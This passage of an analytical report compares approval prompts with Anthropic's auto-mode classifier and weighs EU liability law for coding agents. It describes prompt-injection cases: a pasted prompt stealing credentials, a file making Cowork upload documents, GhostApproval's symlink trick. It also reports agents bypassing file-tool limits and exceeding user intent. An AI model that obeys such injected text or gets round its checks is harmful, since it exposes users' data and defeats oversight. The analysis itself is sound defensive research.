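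Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier, the separate model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
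| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone, and missed more than one in ten.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, differences between testers could explain part of the drop.

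Developers at work might do better than the testers did. They know their own projects and have more to lose than the testers, who could reasonably assume that nothing was at stake in a study environment. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers but doesn't describe their programming experience. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. Even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, they would still miss more than half.

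The test was easy in another respect, because the command was clearly dangerous and nothing in the prompt disguised it, unlike in GhostApproval or Checkmarx's attack. The same testers would probably have caught a disguised attack at a lower rate than 13.6%.

Anthropic's figures for this experiment don't include how many harmless commands either side refused. A classifier that blocked nearly everything would also have caught most of the dangerous commands. But this classifier wrongly blocked very few actions in Anthropic's earlier tests on ordinary work, which suggests that it wasn't simply blocking nearly everything here.

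The result weakens Anthropic's answer to Checkmarx a year earlier, that users have to review every prompt carefully. About six in seven testers approved a command that the prompt showed plainly. A vendor could reply that the information was on the screen and that a common mistake is still a mistake. But when a safeguard fails that often in ordinary use, the vendor has good reason not to treat an approval as the user's informed decision.

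### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions of real work from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, and the account owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, 0 meant an easily reversible change to local files, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

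Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't describe Claude Code sessions in general. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged sessions in the two modes for different reasons. For example, if they flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode was no safer. People also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

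The 6.3% includes harmful actions the agent took on its own initiative, so it isn't a count of attacks either. Some of those actions may have run under a standing rule without an approval prompt. The figures are consistent with the experiment but are much weaker evidence that replacing the user with a classifier prevents harm.

### Limits that hold whatever the user answers

Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. This is a drop in interruptions, not in attacks, though users can give more attention to the few prompts that remain.

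An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why it helps to have limits that don't depend on the user. According to the company, one of its researchers sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The employee pasted the prompt, which included an instruction, among routine steps, to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

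The instruction came from the user, so a check on whether the agent was following the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. A request for approval would have gone to this same employee, whom the attacker had already deceived. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence here was to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and block the connection.

Sandboxes can still permit too much. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs commands in a virtual machine that limits which servers those commands can contact. The virtual machine allowed access to Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs them to work. In an attack that outside researchers reported, a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox correctly enforced its rule, which restricted the destination server but not whose account received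 the files. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

Anthropic gave Cowork this stricter design because it didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. It said approval suited Claude Code because the average user was a developer who could read such commands. That explanation fits badly with its defence of Claude Desktop's extensions, which some non-programmers also use. Anthropic has since moved local MCP servers outside Cowork's virtual machine, where it treats them as software that the user or an administrator chose to install.

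### Reviewing changes after the agent has made them

A user who sees a command before it runs has to predict what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, propose that users review the results instead. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. Prompt injection was a cause in 21 of them, but far more often the model had simply done the wrong thing.

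The collection shows how safeguards failed, but not how often agents cause damage, because people don't publish reports of uneventful sessions. In 77 reports, the agent used a shell command to get around a restriction on its own file tools. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command and missed its effect. Sandboxes contributed to 41, often by blocking legitimate work. The program then prompts the user for permission to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts, users turn the sandbox off.

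Zhong and colleagues built a Linux filesystem called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the original files unchanged. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. When the work is finished, the user reviews the changes and decides whether to keep them. YoloFS can also ask the user before the agent opens sensitive files, and the user can adjust those rules as the work proceeds.

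In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and needed less input from the user.

This approach addresses two problems from the disputed cases. After approving `npm test`, a developer could see which files the script had changed. A filesystem also handles the file that a program actually writes to, so a symbolic link should not be able to disguise the result as it did in GhostApproval.

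Undoing a change doesn't help once a secret has left the machine. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in the reports that involved an incident or a demonstrated attack. To prevent them, YoloFS has to stop the agent from reading the secret, which can mean asking the user another question. The final review also depends on the user's attention, and a tired user can accept every change with one click. But the user reviews visible results once, instead of judging dozens of commands whose effects they have to guess.

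### How auto mode decides

Auto mode removes most of these questions. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most reading and most edits inside the project without further review. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including most shell commands. Before the agent reads web pages, files or other material, a separate check scans them for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

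The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. As Anthropic describes the original design, Claude Code removes the contents of files and web pages, the agent's explanations and the short descriptions that accompany commands from the classifier's input. An attacker's text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and its decision can't be influenced by the agent's arguments or by a false description of the kind Checkmarx produced.

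Anthropic tested the system before its launch on 24 March 2026. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the second group could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions at a prompt, so people do catch some of these mistakes.

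In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might interpret a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic counts this as an error, but its own position on TrustFall relies on a similar inference from general approval to consent for a specific action.

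In later tests of deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic says that after it improved the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and that part of the gain came on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, attacks on the latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Nearly all the protection in this test came from the models, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, and an attacker who adapted them to the current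 ones might do better.

Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved it. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives a reason for caution. Rehberger got an attacker's code to run in auto mode through a series of steps that each looked reasonable alone.

### Who is responsible when nobody approved the action

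In every dispute over an approval prompt, the vendor could point to the user's click. In auto mode, the user may never have seen the action, so the vendor can point only to the choice of mode, and many users just started with the default. The first session that starts in auto mode by default shows a notice linking to Anthropic's documentation. Some users who had previously chosen another mode are asked whether to switch, but new users don't have to confirm anything.

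In Manual mode, users can also switch to auto mode from an approval prompt for a shell command, which may offer the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Someone who picks that answer has chosen auto mode, though perhaps mainly to stop the prompts.

Anthropic's general statement about responsibility doesn't fit auto mode well. In late August 2026, ten days after the new default began to take effect, Anthropic still told users that they were responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. On the same page, it said that in auto mode a classifier reviews actions "instead of you". The two statements are compatible if the first applies only when Claude Code asks for approval, but then the first doesn't establish who is responsible for actions Claude Code takes without asking.

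The bounty policy of May 2026 doesn't mention auto mode. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as informative and described auto mode as a convenience feature. So Anthropic can reject a report even if no user approved the harmful action.

There is a good argument against treating every missed attack as a vulnerability. A classifier is probabilistic, and Anthropic publishes its error rates. If every miss needed a CVE, Anthropic would be issuing advisories indefinitely, and none would correspond to a specific fault that a developer could fix. Microsoft takes a similar view of UAC. Anthropic also warned users at launch, when *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) recommended isolated environments, and the current documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

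This argument shows that a miss by the classifier needn't be a security bug, but it doesn't show that the user is responsible for the miss. Anthropic built the classifier, made it the default and told users that it catches far more dangerous commands than people do. A user who relied on that claim wasn't careless. Anthropic could refuse to issue a CVE and still accept responsibility for the failure without contradicting itself.

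A flaw that let an action skip the classifier altogether would be different. Anthropic states that when its server should review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. An attack that got the action to run unreviewed would resemble the approval-prompt bypasses that Anthropic already accepts as flaws.

Anthropic has a stronger case for holding users responsible when they overrule a block. In auto mode, a general statement such as "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block. The user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. The permission normally covers only that action. This is a far stricter test of consent than pressing Enter at a trust prompt, so a user who passes it has probably understood what they are allowing.

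Users can also approve a blocked action from a list, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking them. Most of the blocked actions will probably be harmless. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then at the error rates from March the classifier would block about 48 of every 10,000 actions, 8 of them dangerous and 40 harmless. Users could learn that a block is usually a false alarm, but they would have 48 actions to consider instead of 10,000, and a careful person could read them all.

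## What the law says about a deceived user's consent

When Anthropic closed Wiz's GhostApproval report as informative, it applied the rules of its own bounty program. It had no power to decide whether a user who lost files to such an attack could claim compensation. The user never agreed to those rules, and a court would not have to follow them.

A closed report might help the user because it shows that the vendor knew about the problem. A vendor doesn't admit that it owes anyone money by fixing a flaw.

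Two recent EU laws are relevant. The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers, and the Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities act against insecure products. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on a user who approved a misleading prompt from an AI agent, so how these laws apply to that user can only be inferred from their texts.

### Which agents the Product Liability Directive covers

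The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for certain damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly includes software, whether users install it or use it over the internet, so a coding agent would count as a product. It also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

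A vendor can't avoid liability just by giving the agent away. The Directive exempts open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex are open source, but a company that publishes an agent to attract customers for its models is probably acting commercially.

The Directive's start date is a bigger obstacle. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The product versions in the disputes of 2025 and 2026 came out earlier, so the 1985 rules still govern any product liability claim about them.

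The law is less clear about an agent that launched in 2025 and has been updated since. An update makes it a new product only if it is a "substantial modification", broadly an unforeseen change to what the product does that also increases or alters the danger, so a vendor could argue years later that its agent is still the old product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of European Commission guidance, describes a similar approach under the other law, where a later version counts as newly placed on the market only if it substantially modifies the original. A routine bug fix would not qualify. Making Auto mode the default might, because it changes who reviews the agent's actions, but that is a guess about how a court would see it.

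Claimants also depend on their own country's legislation. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to implement the Directive. A directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until a state has implemented it, so residents of a state that misses the deadline could be left with the older rules for a while. National laws should be similar, because the Directive forbids stricter or looser rules on most points.

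### Whether a misleading prompt makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, not by what the injured person believed. They must also consider the product's design and presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A cybersecurity vulnerability can by itself make a product defective.

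Several passages in the Directive's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them as the articles do, favour a user who clicked yes. Under the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Someone who approves the fiftieth prompt of the day without reading it is in a similar position. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so a vendor would struggle to argue that such approvals are unforeseeable.

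According to the preamble, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An instruction in the documentation to review every command would not be a complete defence, although a court could take it into account.

The vendor could respond that everyone knows a coding agent runs commands, and nobody can expect such a tool to be harmless whatever they approve. If the product is for developers, a court may assume that its users can read a command. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists or the vendor later released an update, so the link warning that Anthropic added to Claude Code would not prove that versions without it were defective.

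These arguments fit `npm test` better than GhostApproval, where expertise would not have helped a user notice that the prompt named the wrong file. A court could reasonably find that people are entitled to expect an edit prompt to identify the file that will change. GhostApproval would then be the strongest case for a defect among the disputes over approved actions.

The Directive contains a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, which member states may restrict, but it applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. It doesn't cover a danger that experts understand but can't eliminate, so a vendor would need to show more than that nobody yet knows how to prevent prompt injection. Programmers have also known about deceptive symbolic links for decades. The vendor's remaining argument would be that people can't reasonably expect protection that no vendor can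 provide, which concerns whether the product was defective in the first place.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The company holds most of the evidence, so a claimant who shows a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, which might include a bounty program's internal notes on an earlier report. If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant may rebut this. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

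### The attacker's part and the user's part

In every such case, a third party wrote the malicious instruction. Under the Directive, another party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the preamble mentions third parties who exploit a vulnerability. So if the agent was defective, the vendor can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker, who has usually disappeared.

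A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if an injured user's own fault contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

The vendors' usual answer, that the user approved the action, would probably carry most weight here. The Directive lists seven grounds on which a company can escape liability, and consent isn't one of them. A click would matter only as evidence that the user was at fault or that the product was safe enough. A court could also order the vendor to pay for only part of the loss. If it valued the loss at €1,000 and reduced the award by 30% because the user had been careless, the vendor would pay €700. Bug-bounty reviewers, by contrast, can only accept a report or close it.

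Clicking "yes" is not automatically careless, and a user who believed a prompt that named a harmless file seems to have done nothing wrong. The vendor could still argue that opening a stranger's project was itself careless. That argument would be more persuasive against someone who ignored a specific warning about the project than against someone who opened it to check whether it was safe.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

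Still, the Directive would help few of the people in these disputes. Only natural persons can claim, or those who take over or pursue their claims, such as insurers. A company can't claim for its own losses.

The Directive also covers only death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Damage to a laptop used for both work and private life therefore counts, but damage to a file used for both does not, because the European Union excluded mixed-use data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A self-employed programmer can't recover the value of a client's source code, despite being a natural person.

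Data theft is another gap in the Directive. Its preamble distinguishes destroyed or corrupted data from leaked data, and neither a privacy infringement nor a purely financial loss triggers liability by itself. Most of the attacks described so far aimed to steal access keys or run a stranger's program. If a stolen key led to a large cloud bill, the user's loss would be purely financial, so they would probably have no claim under the Directive. Users may not be compensated even for destroyed files if they can restore them from a backup for free.

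The Directive still allows claims under national contract and negligence law, and claims for compensation under data protection law. Those rules vary by country, and a negligence claim, unlike one under the Directive, normally requires proof that the vendor was careless.

### Whether a vendor's threat model can narrow the legal definition

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates hardware and software that connect to a device or network. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, although each state sets its own detailed rules on penalties. In June 2025 the Council of the European Union circulated a correction to the Act, *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025), under the procedure for obvious errors. Law firms writing in mid-2026 still gave the original dates for the main duties and the reporting duties.

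The Act covers software that users download and run, as well as any remote processing by the manufacturer that the software needs to work. Claude Code appears to be covered, since it runs on the user's machine and depends on a model on Anthropic's servers. A service that runs entirely in a browser, such as ChatGPT's agent builder, probably isn't covered, since Orrick reports that remotely executed software regularly falls outside the Act. The Product Liability Directive covers both kinds of software.

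The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition contains no conditions about whether the attack needs a click, whether the user trusted the folder or whether the vendor's threat model includes the attack. Read literally, it covers an approval prompt that names the wrong file, since an attacker can use the error to get a user to approve a harmful change.

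Vendors have some influence over how the law applies to them. The Act requires only a level of security appropriate to the risks, and the manufacturer assesses those risks itself. The manufacturer also describes the product's intended purpose in its documentation, where it could say that its agent is only for projects the user already trusts.

But the assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable use, meaning use likely to result from predictable human behaviour, even if the manufacturer never intended it. Developers predictably open unfamiliar projects in coding agents. According to Orrick, under the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, a manufacturer can't assess risk by its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose.

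The better reading is therefore that a vendor can use a threat model to explain why it chose certain protections, but not to remove a foreseeable attack from the legal definition. This reading is an inference, and the guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities are expected to use the guidance to interpret the rules consistently.

### Secure defaults and changes the user did not authorise

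From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell covered products with a "secure by default configuration", unless the product is tailor-made for a business customer that has agreed otherwise. This makes the manufacturer responsible for the initial settings, so a vendor would find it harder to blame users for a default they never changed.

How far this goes is debatable. In TrustFall, Claude Code preselected "Yes, I trust this folder", and a regulator might object to a default answer that lets a stranger's program start. A vendor could reply that the default configuration is secure because the program doesn't start until the user presses Enter. Auto mode asks users fewer questions, but it could still be the more secure default, because Anthropic can cite evidence that its classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do.

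Another requirement, more relevant to the dispute over consent, is that products must protect data, programs and configuration against any "manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". In GhostApproval, the user authorised a change to one file and the agent changed another. The product failed to protect the second file if authorisation means agreeing to a particular change, but not if it means clicking yes to whatever the agent then does. The Act doesn't define the term. The first reading seems more natural, because the requirement would achieve little if an attacker could obtain authorisation by deceiving the user.

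This requirement applies where the risk assessment shows it is relevant, and a vendor that considers it irrelevant must justify that in its technical documentation. Authorities can demand the documentation, so the vendor would have to defend to officials the argument that a bounty reviewer now makes in a two-line reply.

Breaches of the main security duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines don't go to the victims, but a breach could help a victim who sues under the Product Liability Directive. Under that directive, courts presume a product is defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. The court would decide whether a particular cybersecurity requirement qualifies.

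The main duties apply to products placed on the market before December 2027 only if they are substantially modified later. Agents change so quickly that most will probably meet that condition eventually, but a vendor and a regulator could disagree about when.

### Reporting duties since September 2026

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to older products. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning to the designated national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours. It must provide more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users, and if it doesn't do so in time, the national team may do so instead.

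A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in a system "without permission of the system owner". Researchers who test an attack on their own machines don't trigger the duty. There was no sign of real attacks using GhostApproval when Wiz published it, so the duty would not have applied even if it had been in force.

A vendor's argument that the user gave permission by clicking yes would seem weak, because the user gave the agent permission to make an edit, not the attacker permission to access the system. On a company laptop, the person who clicked usually doesn't own the system either. Manufacturers must separately report severe incidents affecting a product's security, including those that lead to malicious code running on a user's systems, and the definition of a severe incident doesn't mention permission.

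If regulators accept this reading, a vendor could close a report as informative and still have to notify the authorities and warn its users once criminals began using the attack. Researchers no longer have to rely on the vendor alone, because anyone may report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA, though neither has to rule on whether the vendor was right to refuse the report.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including how serious they are and which products they affect. The Act doesn't require a CVE, but a vendor that quietly fixed a flaw and called it hardening would need to be confident that the flaw was not legally a vulnerability.

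### Vendors' terms and CISA's guidance

Vendors' contracts, however, limit their liability to users. In US consumer terms from 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each capped their total liability at $100 or the user's payments over a set period, whichever was higher. The period was the previous six months for Anthropic and twelve for OpenAI. Google's general US terms set the limit at $200 or twelve months' fees. Companies revise these terms often and use different versions in Europe, so a claimant would need the text in force when the damage occurred.

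None of these limits would reduce a valid claim under the Product Liability Directive, which forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or cap their liability to an injured person. National law can't impose a cap either. The limits could still apply to losses the Directive doesn't cover, such as a company's lost source code or the charges run up with a stolen key. Whether a limit holds there depends on national law, which often protects consumers more than businesses.

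The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urges software makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes and to ship products with secure defaults in its Secure by Design guidance, first published with partner agencies in 2023. A company that followed this advice would treat frequent mistaken approvals as a problem with its design. But the guidance is voluntary, and a deceived user can't sue a company for ignoring it. At most, a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would do.

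### The same click at home and at work

Suppose someone downloads a project and asks a coding agent to set it up. The agent asks to edit `project_settings.json`, and the user agrees. As in GhostApproval, that file is actually a link to a startup file elsewhere on the machine, so the edit changes the startup file. The next time the user opens a terminal, the attacker's code copies the user's access keys and deletes their files. Suppose also that the agent reached the market after 9 December 2026 and that the user's country has implemented the Directive.

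In the first case, a hobbyist at home loses a collection of family photographs and has no backup. The Directive covers this loss because the photographs were not used for work. The hobbyist would argue that the agent was defective because its prompt named the wrong file. Neither the attacker's involvement nor the vendor's terms would reduce the vendor's liability. A court would have little reason to find the hobbyist at fault for believing the prompt.

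The hobbyist might win and still receive little. Compensation would include the cost of recovering the photographs, but the value of any that can't be recovered and any payment for distress would depend on national law. If the attacker used the stolen keys to run up a €2,000 cloud bill, the hobbyist would probably have to seek that money under contract or negligence law, where the vendor's limit might apply.

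Suppose the user is an employee working on a company laptop, and the deleted files are the company's source code. The prompt was just as misleading and the vendor could have prevented the attack just as easily, but the company can't claim under the Directive because it isn't a natural person and the data was used for work. The employee could claim only for any private files that were also deleted.

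| Loss | Hobbyist at home | Employee at work |
|---|---|---|
| Private photographs destroyed | Covered | Covered, if they belong to the employee |
| Source code used for work destroyed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bill from stolen access keys | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The company would have to rely on its contract with the vendor and on national law. A large company may have negotiated better terms, while a small one has probably accepted the vendor's standard limit on liability. If the stolen keys exposed the personal data of the company's customers, those customers might also have claims under data protection law, possibly against the company itself.

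The Cyber Resilience Act protects businesses as well as consumers, so the vendor's duties would be the same in both cases. Once the vendor learned of the attack, it would probably have to notify the authorities and warn its users. From December 2027, an authority could also order it to correct the prompt or fine it for an insecure design. The company would benefit from a safer product, but it would have to recover the cost of its lost source code some other way.
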